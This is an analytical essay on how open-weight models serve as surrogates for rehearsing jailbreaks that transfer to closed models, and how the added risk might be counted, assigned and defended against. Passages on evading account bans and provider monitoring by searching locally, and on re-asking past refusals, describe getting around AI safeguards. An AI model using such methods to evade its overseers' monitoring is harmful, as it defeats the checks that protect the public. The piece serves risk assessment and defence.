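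The altered pictures degraded more than 20 systems for labelling image regions, finding objects, writing captions or answering questions about pictures. The attacker never queried these systems. The method worked even when a system used a version of CLIP with a different architecture from the attacker's copy.

This was an easier task than jailbreaking because Hu and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy as success, whereas a jailbreak has to make the model write something in particular. Sharing an image encoder was enough for mistakes to transfer between models in their tests, but it usually wasn't enough for jailbreaks to transfer in the tests by Schaeffer's team.

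Products that share a whole language model with an open release are probably more exposed. The near-copies in the same tests did share some jailbreaks, and a lightly adjusted open model is a similar case. A company with such a product can't do much about release decisions, because the surrogate was public before the product existed. It can add safety classifiers that the open model lacks, or adjust the model until it is no longer a near-copy, though nobody has shown how much adjustment that takes.

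### Size and safety training

A surrogate's size matters as well as its origins. Cui and colleagues found that transfer generally improves with a bigger surrogate or a smaller target. They made images on Qwen2-VL models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters and tried them on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. All five models come from Alibaba, so the comparison shows the effect of size within one family, but not whether a large unrelated model makes a better surrogate than a small related one.

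If the trend continues, each larger open release will give attackers a better surrogate, including against closed models that attacks built on small surrogates failed to break. Cui and colleagues expect this but haven't tested it. The higher success rate on GPT-5 with gpt-oss-120b as the surrogate fits the trend, although that study used conversations instead of images and tested only one surrogate.

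A good surrogate also needs decent safeguards of its own. Cui and colleagues made their image on different open models, and it made attacks on other models more successful in every case, but it helped least when made on LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral. That model had complied with 80% of the plain requests on one of their lists, compared with 18% for Qwen2-VL-7B. They blame its weak safety training, which is plausible because a search on a weakly defended model doesn't have to find anything that would overcome a better-defended one.

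This makes the thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face poor practice targets, though they may be useful for writing attacks or for direct misuse. It also means a developer who carefully trains an open model to refuse could be giving attackers a more realistic surrogate. The effect on LLaVA is one result from one study, and it would be a weak argument for publishing models without safeguards, because those models are easier to misuse directly.

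### Gaps at frontier scale

The models in Angell's study handle only text, have at most 70 billion parameters, and came out no later than December 2024. The team left mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, to future work, though many of the largest open models now have that design. The closed models in Xiang's study date from 2024 or earlier.

Only a closed provider can compute the similarity between an open model and its current closed model, because the formula needs the internal representations of both. Attackers have to guess the similarity from the open model's developer or answers, or test their jailbreaks. A closed provider could measure the similarity whenever a large open model appears and learn which releases most resemble its product, although Angell's result gives no score below which the provider could safely ignore a release.

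To test this ranking, researchers would need to run the same attack on several open models of different sizes, including a sibling of the target, a model distilled from it and an unrelated one. They would then send the results to the same current closed model and compare them with plain requests and a good query-only attack. None of these studies did that, so ranking siblings above imitators and imitators above unrelated models remains a reasonable guess for frontier models.

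## How marginal risk is counted, and against which baseline

A new open model may be an excellent surrogate for closed models but leave attackers no better off if they could already download one that works just as well. Its marginal risk depends as much on what attackers had before as on the model itself.

### The six steps

Most discussions of marginal risk go back to a February 2024 position paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It examines how much open models add to misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. For instance, both an open model and the internet can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. The paper's 25 authors include staff of Meta and Hugging Face, two companies with an interest in open release.

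They propose six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law, deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
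6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the steps and found six incomplete. They say an incomplete study may still be right, but can't by itself show that open models add risk. They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because users can adapt an open image model to a particular person and easily get round its safeguards.

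Surrogate attacks aren't among the seven kinds of misuse. An appendix table does include the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, but as an example of safety research that open models make possible. The transfer of attacks is therefore listed as a benefit of open release and isn't assessed as a risk.

### Applying the steps to rehearsal

The framework can still account for this threat. The attacker wants help that only a closed model can give and practises on an open one to get it. Kapoor and colleagues want assessors to specify the attacker's resources. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and suggests specifying six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and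 time.

An attacker who rehearses on an open-weight model needs enough technical skill to search for jailbreaks and enough accounts to survive a few bans, but must also lack some ability that the best models could supply. Few people may fit that description. But a skilled attacker can post a working jailbreak online for the less skilled, so far more people may benefit from the open-weight model than could rehearse on it themselves.

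The existing risk is the rate at which attackers already break the closed model, whether by querying it directly or by practising on older open models. The existing defences are the closed provider's classifiers, monitoring and bans. A developer who plans to publish weights can usually see only its own defences, so a company that publishes a sibling of its closed product is best placed to assess the marginal risk.

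To gather evidence of marginal risk, the developer could attack a closed model twice before the release, once using the best surrogate already available and once using the new model, with the same budget each time. If the closed model is a competitor's product, the developer's accounts might be blocked.

The fifth step works differently here than for most misuse, because the company that would have to defend itself didn't publish the model. Kapoor and colleagues want assessments to anticipate new defences, including those that people build with open models.

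An estimate of marginal risk also depends on assumptions, mainly about how many attackers there are, how well attacks developed on a new surrogate transfer to models that don't exist yet, and how long the best closed models will stay ahead.

### A formula for the extra harm

A simple formula shows how these quantities fit together:

extra harm = *N* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *g*

*N* is the number of attempts to break the closed model over some period, such as a year. *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the shares of attempts that succeed before and after the release. *g* is the share of successful breaks that give the attacker help no open model would. The difference *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub> is a form of surrogate uplift in which the attacker has every previously public open model both before and after the release.

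The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume 1,000 attempts a year.

| Release | *p*<sub>0</sub> | *p*<sub>1</sub> | *g* | Extra cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model much like existing open ones | 10% | 12% | 5% | 1 |
| The first close sibling of the closed model | 10% | 30% | 5% | 10 |
| The same sibling, when open models can already do everything attackers want | 10% | 30% | 0% | 0 |

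In the second row, successful breaks rise from 100 to 300 after the release, but most of them give attackers nothing new. The number that give attackers something new rises from 5 to 15, so the release adds 10 of these.

*g* has to mean the same thing before and after the release, or the subtraction makes no sense. The simplest way to ensure this is to measure *g* against all the open models available after the release, including the new one. If the new model can do a task that previously required a closed model, that task does not count towards *g* and belongs in a separate calculation of direct misuse of the open model.

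The formula also treats *N* as fixed, but a good surrogate might encourage more people to try. If the release in the first row also doubled the number of attempts, the cases in which a closed model gave unique help would rise from 5 to 12 a year, so the release would add 7 cases instead of 1. A release could also reduce *N* if some attackers found the new model good enough to use directly.

The example's biggest simplification is using one success rate for every request. Closed providers can put their strongest safeguards around the most dangerous capabilities, which are often the ones that open models lack. In the example, 50 of the 1,000 attempts seek help that only the closed model can give. Suppose special classifiers keep the success rate on those 50 at 2% before the release and 4% after it, while the rate on everything else rises to 30%. The release then adds one case instead of ten.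 An average success rate over a general list such as AdvBench would hide this difference, so a developer would need to test dangerous requests separately.

Even a correct count of cases doesn't measure how much harm they cause. One case could be a slightly better phishing email or a working exploit for a hospital's software, and an attacker who gets help may still fail. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework offers no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it. Ten extra cases might be acceptable for one model and not for another.

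### How the baseline changes the answer

The baseline is whatever value the assessor uses for *p*<sub>0</sub>. The next table uses the modest release from the first row of the previous table, with a 12% success rate after release and *g* at 5%, and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline | Success rate before release | Success rate after release | Extra cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model assumed unbreakable | 0% | 12% | 6 |
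| No open models exist | 2% | 12% | 5 |
| Existing open models | 10% | 12% | 1 |
| Closed model assumed breakable on every attempt | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A legislature deciding whether to allow open release at all could reasonably compare the world with open models to a world without any. For a single developer, the more useful baseline is the set of open models that attackers can already download, because a comparison to a world without open models would count the effects of every earlier release as effects of the new one.

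Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines and recommend comparing an open release with both a closed release and the status quo. They caution against assuming that closed models are safe, because those models' safeguards also fail. Their appendix criticises earlier studies of cyberattacks and bioweapons for ignoring what attackers could do with a jailbroken closed model.

That criticism is sound for direct misuse. If a criminal can already get malware from a jailbroken closed model, an open model that writes equally good malware adds little. The same comparison can become circular for rehearsal, because a new surrogate might change how easy the closed model is to break. An assessor who takes that ease as given has assumed that the uplift is zero. The last row of the table shows no extra cases however good the surrogate is.

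The assumption is close to the truth for some closed models and wrong for others. In Rodríguez Béjar's experiments, GPT-5 was far easier to jailbreak than either Claude model. A better surrogate can't add much when nearly any jailbreak works, but it could help attackers more against a well-defended model. The assumption is therefore most misleading for the providers who have spent the most on safeguards.

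A baseline can also include what others would release later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision to withhold weights. It treats one part of marginal risk as a delay, measured separately for each actor, and allows for adversaries who find substitutes elsewhere. For rehearsal, the relevant delay is how long attackers would wait for an equally good surrogate from someone else. If a competitor would publish one four months later, withholding the close sibling in the example would prevent about 3 cases instead of 10. But the competitor could excuse its own release the same way, by pointing to the sibling.

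Zhang notes that marginal-risk comparisons can mislead because they need a shared counterfactual baseline, which is often hard to establish. Two developers with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions if they chose different baselines.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The value of *g* depends on what the best closed models can do that open models can't. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since Epoch's previous estimate, in October 2025, of three months and about 7 points.

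Cyberattack is the area where closed models are most likely to offer attackers something open-weight models don't. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, in two ways. On 70 separate hacking tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it had fewer tests of that kind, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

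Epoch AI more recently reported a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, as of October 2026. The tests and models differ, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since the summer.

Several people think such estimates are inaccurate. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the same were true of Epoch's index, its four-month estimate would be closer to eight months. The newsletter Interconnects points out that Epoch and the US government both test models in a simple standard setup, without the coding tools the models were trained to use. An attacker would probably use better tools, and it's unclear whether open or closed models would gain more from them.

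The ranking also varies by task. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws, GLM-5.3 beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it trailed both. An attacker who only wants to find known flaws may have no reason to jailbreak a closed model, but one who wants to exploit them may still have one.

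A marginal-risk assessment can go out of date quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models even to search for software flaws automatically. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

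### From a lag in months to a value for *g*

A lag of four months indicates roughly how long a new closed capability stays exclusive, but *g* also depends on how many attackers want that capability. Someone trying to break into a well-defended network might gain a great deal from those four months, while someone asking for a phishing email gains nothing.

*g* is also likely to rise and fall, peaking just after a closed model makes a big advance and shrinking as open models catch up. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it says its results don't predict whether open models will match them. If open models take longer than usual to catch up, breaking the closed models will stay valuable for longer.

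The relevant gap is between open models and the closed models that the public can use. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities, so an ordinary attacker can't send it a jailbreak. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but that it was less capable than publicly released models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

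Attackers also have good reasons to use an open model whenever it is capable enough. AISI's testers met few refusals from the open models they tried, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, they got past it by asking again. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

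Transfer studies rarely provide evidence about *g*, but Rodríguez Béjar's results offer a hint. In every conversation the team replayed on GPT-5, the surrogate's answers had already received the top harm score, so by that measure the attacker had nothing to gain from GPT-5, and *g* would be zero. But a capped scale might miss ways in which GPT-5's best answers were better. The surrogate also acted as the judge, and it may not recognise an answer more expert than its own.

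A direct measurement of *g* wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could take the requests that succeeded on the closed model, put them to the best open model with its refusals removed, and have experts compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The share of requests on which the closed model was clearly more useful would estimate *g*.

### Small releases that add up

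Suppose ten developers each publish a slightly better surrogate, and each release raises the success rate by 2 percentage points, from 10% to 12%, then to 14%, and eventually to 30%. With the same 1,000 attempts and *g* at 5%, each release adds one case a year over the previous one. A rule that allows any release adding fewer than two cases a year would approve all ten, because the baseline moves up with each release. Together they add 10 cases a year, as many as the close sibling that the same rule would have blocked.

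The sum depends on surrogates adding up in this way, and they may not. An attacker mostly needs one good surrogate, so a tenth model that resembles the target no more closely than the first nine may add almost nothing. It might still add a little, since Zou's team got better results by searching on several models at once. Closed models also change, so a surrogate that closely matches this year's product may match its successor poorly. The success rate would then fall again without anyone withdrawing a model.

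*g* can also fall during the sequence. If open models improved so much over the ten releases that *g* dropped from 5% to 1%, attackers would get unique help from the closed model 3 times a year at the end, down from 5 at the start, even though they broke it three times as often. Almost all the growth in harm would then come from direct misuse of the open models. But Epoch estimates that open models lagged closed ones overall by three months in late 2025 and four months in 2026, which suggests that closed models are advancing about as fast as open ones. As long as that continues, there is no reason to expect *g* to shrink towards zero, and the objection still holds.

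Another reply is that a developer controls only its own releases. Withholding the seventh model wouldn't remove the first six from anyone's hard drive, so the developer is right to ask only what its own release changes. That is a fair answer on whether this company should publish this model. But every developer in the sequence could make the same argument, so it never gives any of them a reason to stop.

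Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on open models in general, makes a more optimistic argument. It argues that AI will make an attack twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that governments will react to the first small disasters. A gradual increase is therefore safer than a sudden one because it gives warning. The essay also counters that bioterrorism is very rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no attempts at all between the small increase and the large one.

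A government can act on a warning about rehearsal only if the warning is visible. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a jailbroken closed model helped, or that the attacker found the jailbreak on an open one. The closed model's provider is more likely to notice the jailbreak in its logs, and it can respond without waiting for a law. A government that reacted late could stop new releases, but the open models already published would remain available.

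Using two baselines would meet much of the objection. A developer would compare its model with the open models available today and with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2026. In the example, the sixth release would still add one case against the fifth, but the second comparison would show a total of six. Someone would then have to decide how large a total is acceptable and which developer has to hold back when it is reached. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can show where developers need to coordinate but can't make them do it. A developer has even less reason to hold back when most of the harm would fall on other companies' products.

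## The cost that an open release puts on other developers

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not take it. The usual example is a factory that dirties a river and leaves a fishery downstream to deal with the water. The argument that open-weight releases work the same way has four steps:

1. Publishing a model's weights gives attackers a surrogate.
2. Some jailbreaks that attackers find on it work on other developers' closed models.
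3. Those developers and the victims of the misuse pay for this, and the publisher doesn't.
4. The publisher therefore gives the cost too little weight when it decides whether to release.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, stated the first two steps soon after the 2023 suffix attack. It argued that developers should not open-source some highly capable future models, at least at first, and concluded from the suffix results that "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others". It overstated the evidence somewhat, since it said the suffixes reliably made models obey and listed Claude among the models affected, although they had hardly worked on Claude 2. The passage was about malicious use and did not discuss who should pay.

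### Whether one more surrogate matters

A publisher can reply that its model adds nothing to the surrogates attackers already have. Seger and colleagues borrow a test for this from Shevlane and Dafoe called counterfactual possession, meaning how likely attackers would be to get the same knowledge if nobody published it. If they would probably get it anyway, publication does little harm.

Most releases pass that test. The exception is a model that resembles a particular closed product much more closely than any model already public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this narrower warning that attackers may use open models to find flaws in *similar* closed ones. Those flaws are harder to find on the closed model alone because its provider controls and monitors access.

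The publisher may not know whether its model is the exception, because only the closed provider can measure how closely the open model resembles its own. Even a conscientious publisher would have to guess at the burden its release puts on other developers, so better incentives alone wouldn't solve the problem.

### Whose flaw it is

A jailbreak works on a closed model only because that model has a weakness, and its owner is the one who can fix it. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) describes how researchers got past closed models' safeguards without any surrogate, by fine-tuning a model through the provider's own service, asking a model to repeat a word, and writing in cipher. Kapoor and colleagues note that the owner of a closed model can also restrict or block access when it sees misuse. Legal scholars would call the closed provider the cheapest cost avoider,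 the party that can prevent the harm at the least expense, and would often leave the cost with it for that reason.

But a fix costs money even when it works. Seger and colleagues contrast AI models with ordinary software, where a patch is fairly easy to write and usually removes the flaw completely. Finding a model's weaknesses takes more time and money, and fixing them is often not straightforward. A provider that responds successfully to a new surrogate has still paid its engineers and probably turned away more legitimate customers.

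Once the weights are released, nobody can recall them, and the closed provider may then be the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Before the release, though, the publisher can easily wait a few weeks while other developers prepare.

In a footnote, Seger and colleagues say that open-sourcing is not to blame for malicious use, because people also misuse closed models that have poor safeguards. This is compatible with the argument, because an externality requires only that a decision raises someone else's costs. A release can do that by making an attack easier, even if the attacker deserves all the blame.

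Some affected developers can't fix the flaw. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that builds AI tests, warns that publishing jailbreak findings is especially risky when the attacks transfer or when they apply to open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally. For example, a jailbreak is useful against a small company that runs someone else's open model in a customer-service product, because attackers can't edit the company's copy. The company also has no provider to push out a fix.

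### Tracing a misuse to a release

If an attacker practises on four open models, then breaks a closed one and uses it to write malware, it would be very hard to show which of the four releases helped. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that open models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for harm. Researchers can test whether two models share an ancestor, but mapping how the models on a site like Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, and most existing methods don't account for distillation.

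The closed provider sees only a prompt, which contains no record of the model someone practised on, so even a complete family tree of models wouldn't identify that model. The provider could run the prompt on the main open models and see where it works best, but the result would only suggest which one was used, not prove it.

A publisher can defend its release by pointing out that nobody can show it did any harm. This is also why the publisher never faces lawsuits or bad publicity over the harm. The best reply is that harm can be estimated without tracing individual cases. Health officials can estimate how many illnesses a factory's smoke causes without identifying the patients. A closed provider can likewise attack its own product with and without the new model and attribute the difference in results to the release, subject to the assumptions discussed in the previous section.

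### Surrogates that closed providers helped to make

Developers may also have built the surrogates partly from closed models' outputs. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on Chinese companies' distillation of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

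Most models from Chinese labs are open-weight. If the agencies are right, American companies have been selling the answers that made some open-weight models more like the companies' own. Angell's experiments, which used much smaller models, suggest that this would also make jailbreaks transfer better. The agencies worry instead about the United States losing its technological lead.

The agencies say that the copying broke the providers' terms of use, so it would be odd to hold the providers responsible for it. The case for holding them responsible is stronger when they allow the distillation. Providers let outside developers distil their models to build products that don't compete with theirs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. A provider that permits this accepts some risk to its own product, but it can't accept risk on behalf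 of other developers. A model distilled from Claude might also help people attack Gemini, and Google would have had no say in whether to allow the distillation.

Providers can make unauthorised copying harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists advice from the agencies, including stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of single subscriptions that carry a whole company's traffic. Providers can also give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or an inconsistent style, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. These measures should make the copy worse and might also make it a worse surrogate, but Angell's experiments didn't test this because the student models learned from unaltered answers. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers also purchase logs of other people's conversations with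 the models, which makes copying hard to stop entirely.

### When the publisher is also the target

The incentives change when the same company publishes the open model and sells the closed one. If a jailbreak developed on gpt-oss works on ChatGPT, OpenAI has to deal with it. A publisher with no closed product doesn't have this problem, and could gain customers if the jailbreak embarrasses a rival.

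The following example uses invented numbers. A release would earn its publisher $3 million in new business. The owner of a similar closed model would lose $4 million on extra defences and on customers it turns away by mistake. The attacks that still got through would cost the public $2 million. People who use the free model would gain either $5 million or $1 million.

| Who decides | What they count | If users gain $5 million | If users gain $1 million |
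|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher with no closed model | $3 million gain, no cost | Release | Release |
| A publisher that owns the closed model | $3 million gain, $4 million cost | Withhold | Withhold |
| Someone who counts everyone's gains and losses | All of the above | Release ($8 million against $6 million) | Withhold ($4 million against $6 million) |

The publisher with no closed model ignores the cost to others, so it wrongly releases a model when users gain little from it. The owner of both models bears much of that cost and receives little of the benefit, so it wrongly withholds a model even when users would gain a lot. Publishers don't collect most of an open model's value, including its value to people who build defences. The fourth step of the argument therefore supports only the conclusion that publishers probably underweight this cost, not that they release too many models.

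Even a company that owns both models bears only part of the cost. In the example, the $2 million of public harm falls on neither company. When Rodríguez Béjar's team replayed conversations from gpt-oss-120b, the attacks succeeded as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-5. If OpenAI had considered only the danger to its own product, it would have left out a similar danger to Google's.

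Unlike a separate publisher, a company that owns both models can compare them internally and strengthen the closed one before it publishes the open one.

### Whether developers count the cost today

The survey by Casper and colleagues, published in March 2026, describes 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. They fall into five groups: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages and tracking them afterwards. None of the 16 concerns harm to other developers' models. The survey cites Angell's study once, as an example of tampering by distillation.

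The omission is surprising because the survey's 22 authors include Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper, and Zico Kolter, a co-author of the suffix attack. They limited the survey to technical measures that matter specifically for open models, and a test of how well a new model serves as a surrogate would have fitted. They may have thought the risk too small to include, or may not have thought of it.

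Casper and colleagues also read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model, and none of the documents mentioned a staged release for safety. Companies may do more than they report, but if they publish this little about misuse of their own models, they are unlikely to be measuring how their releases affect other developers' models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that developers decide whether to publish weights solely on their own judgment, with no shared standards.

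### Notice before release

A publisher could give other developers early access to a model. Researchers already do something similar with attacks. Zou's team, for example, shared its suffixes with four companies before publishing. Casper and colleagues describe gated releases, in which a small group gets a model before the public does. That group could include closed providers, which could measure how closely the new model resembles their own, use it to attack their own product, and strengthen the product before attackers can use the model.

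Advance notice only gives other developers time to prepare, because anyone can download the weights on release day. A few weeks might be enough to retrain a safety classifier but probably not to rebuild a model. The commercial obstacles are bigger, because the publisher would be giving competitors early access to its model, and they would have reason to exaggerate the danger to delay the release. A neutral tester such as the UK's AI Security Institute could receive the model early instead, but it would also need access to the closed models.

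The MLCommons benchmark's advice on publishing jailbreak findings could serve as a standard for what the notice should cover. It recommends considering how well the attack transfers, how easily someone can patch it and how much effort the publication saves an attacker. That advice concerns test results, but a publisher could ask the same questions about model weights.

### Shared jailbreak reports

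Developers can also tell each other about known jailbreaks. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced an agreement to do this. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers threats to the models, dangerous capabilities, and flaws such as jailbreaks, and members may use what they learn only for safety and security. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared collections of jailbreaks. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures.

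*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models probably have the same flaw. The study may have missed sharing through the Forum's exchange, which is confidential and was only a few months old when the team consulted experts in mid-2025. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models still has to notify all five, and the forms range from 7 fields to 53. Some researchers post their jailbreaks on social media instead. The team built a system, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a researcher send one report to many developers at once, but has not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

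Neither scheme covers jailbreaks that an attacker finds and keeps private. The Forum also has no Chinese companies among its six members, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. It plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. Chinese labs are unlikely to be among the first, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly use the same Forum to exchange information about Chinese distillation (Hindustan Times).

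### Liability

Seger and colleagues list liability law as one way governments could enforce safer releases. If publishers had to pay for the harm their models do to others, they would consider that harm when deciding what to release. But a court would face the tracing problem described above, and many publishers are abroad.

Liability could also reward careless closed providers. If a publisher had to compensate every closed provider in full, it would pay the most to those with the weakest safeguards, and every provider would have less reason to improve its safeguards.

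Liability could also discourage the other remedies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. A publisher that warns others about its model creates evidence that it knew of the danger, so a lawyer might advise it to say nothing. One way to avoid this would be to make liability depend on conduct, so that a publisher is protected if it tested its model as a surrogate and gave notice. This would also remove the need to trace an attack to a particular release.

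### Separate safety training for siblings

A company that releases an open-weight model related to its closed one can try to make the two respond differently to attacks. For instance, it could use different examples to train each model to refuse, and avoid distilling the closed model into the open one.

This might not be enough. Angell and colleagues predicted jailbreak transfer from how models represent harmless prompts, and those representations probably depend more on a model's general training than on its refusals. Sibling models with different refusal training might therefore still share most of what makes jailbreaks transfer. But Claude's resistance to the gpt-oss conversations suggests that a target's own safeguards matter.

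A developer could test whether different safety training reduces jailbreak transfer by training two copies of one base model differently and measuring how often jailbreaks made on one copy work on the other. Both copies would need equally good safety training, because a weakly defended open model would be easier to misuse directly. Even if different training reduced transfer, it would protect only the developer's own closed model and not its competitors'.

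## Whether safeguards should be designed for attackers who hold a similar model

A closed provider can't stop other developers from publishing weights, so it has to decide how well equipped it expects attackers to be. This expectation is part of its threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what they want, and what they can do. A safeguard that is strong under one threat model can be useless under another. For example, a limit on failed logins stops someone who guesses passwords but not someone who has stolen one.

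### Three attackers

An attacker who can only query the target, with no similar model to rehearse on, may still use an open model to write his messages. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models, after removing the attacking models' refusals. More capable models wrote better attacks, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacking model. Each strong open release therefore helps this attacker against products already on sale, even if it resembles none of them.

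A better-equipped attacker also rehearses on an open model unrelated to the target. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attacker on image-recognition systems, who can inspect every public model built for the same task but can't train one himself. He can send the target a few inputs, but not the many queries needed to search for an attack directly, because the provider would notice or because a single failure would give him away.

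The best-equipped attacker has a close copy of the target, either a sibling model or one distilled from it. Sitawarin and colleagues exclude this attacker from their definition because distillation involves training a model, but an attacker could use a distilled model that someone else has published. Angell's experiments suggest, though only for open models, that jailbreaks developed on a close copy would transfer to the target more often.

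Real attackers will combine transfer attacks with direct queries to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) strictly defines a transfer attack as one developed without querying the target. Someone trying to break a commercial chatbot has no reason to follow that restriction. He would rehearse on a similar model, then send the chatbot a few messages to adjust whatever nearly worked.

### What the provider stops seeing

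Suppose a provider flags every failed attempt and bans an account after 20 flags. A query-only attacker who needs 2,000 probes to find a working jailbreak uses up 2,000 / 20 = 100 accounts. Another attacker searches locally on an open model, and one in five of the jailbreaks he finds there transfers to the closed model. If each jailbreak independently has that same chance of working, he needs 1/0.2 = 5 probes of the closed model on average. His chance of succeeding before his first account is banned is 1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 99%.

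The table extends these invented numbers to lower rates of transfer.

| Attacker | Average probes to the closed model | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|
| Searches on the closed model | 2,000 | 100 |
| Rehearses, one jailbreak in 5 transfers | 5 | 1 |
| Rehearses, one in 50 transfers | 50 | 3 |
| Rehearses, one in 1,000 transfers | 1,000 | 50 |

This attacker saves accounts even if jailbreaks very rarely transfer, because searching on the closed model uses up so many. But the table's figures are calculated as if each jailbreak had an independent chance of working. Jailbreaks made on one surrogate tend to resemble each other, and if the closed model resists the whole type, they will all fail for the same reason.

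When attackers rehearse on a similar open-weight model, the closed model's provider loses information as well as the chance to ban them. From two thousand failed attempts, the provider can see what an attacker is trying and improve its classifiers before the attacker succeeds. An account with only four failures could belong to a biology student whose coursework keeps setting off the filter.

An attacker who rehearses on an open-weight model can search for a jailbreak unseen, but the closed model's developer can still detect the jailbreak when it is used. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the protections introduced with Claude Opus 4, mainly against people seeking help with biological weapons. Anthropic expects such a person to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and each query gives its monitoring another chance to catch them. Someone who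 wants a single working exploit may have it within minutes, so losing the early warning from the jailbreak search matters more for cyberattacks than for weapons projects.

The advantage also depends on the figure of 2,000 messages for a direct attack. If a direct attack needs only 10 to 50 messages per request, as in the rough estimate for GPT-5 given earlier, it uses one to three accounts, and rehearsing first would save little.

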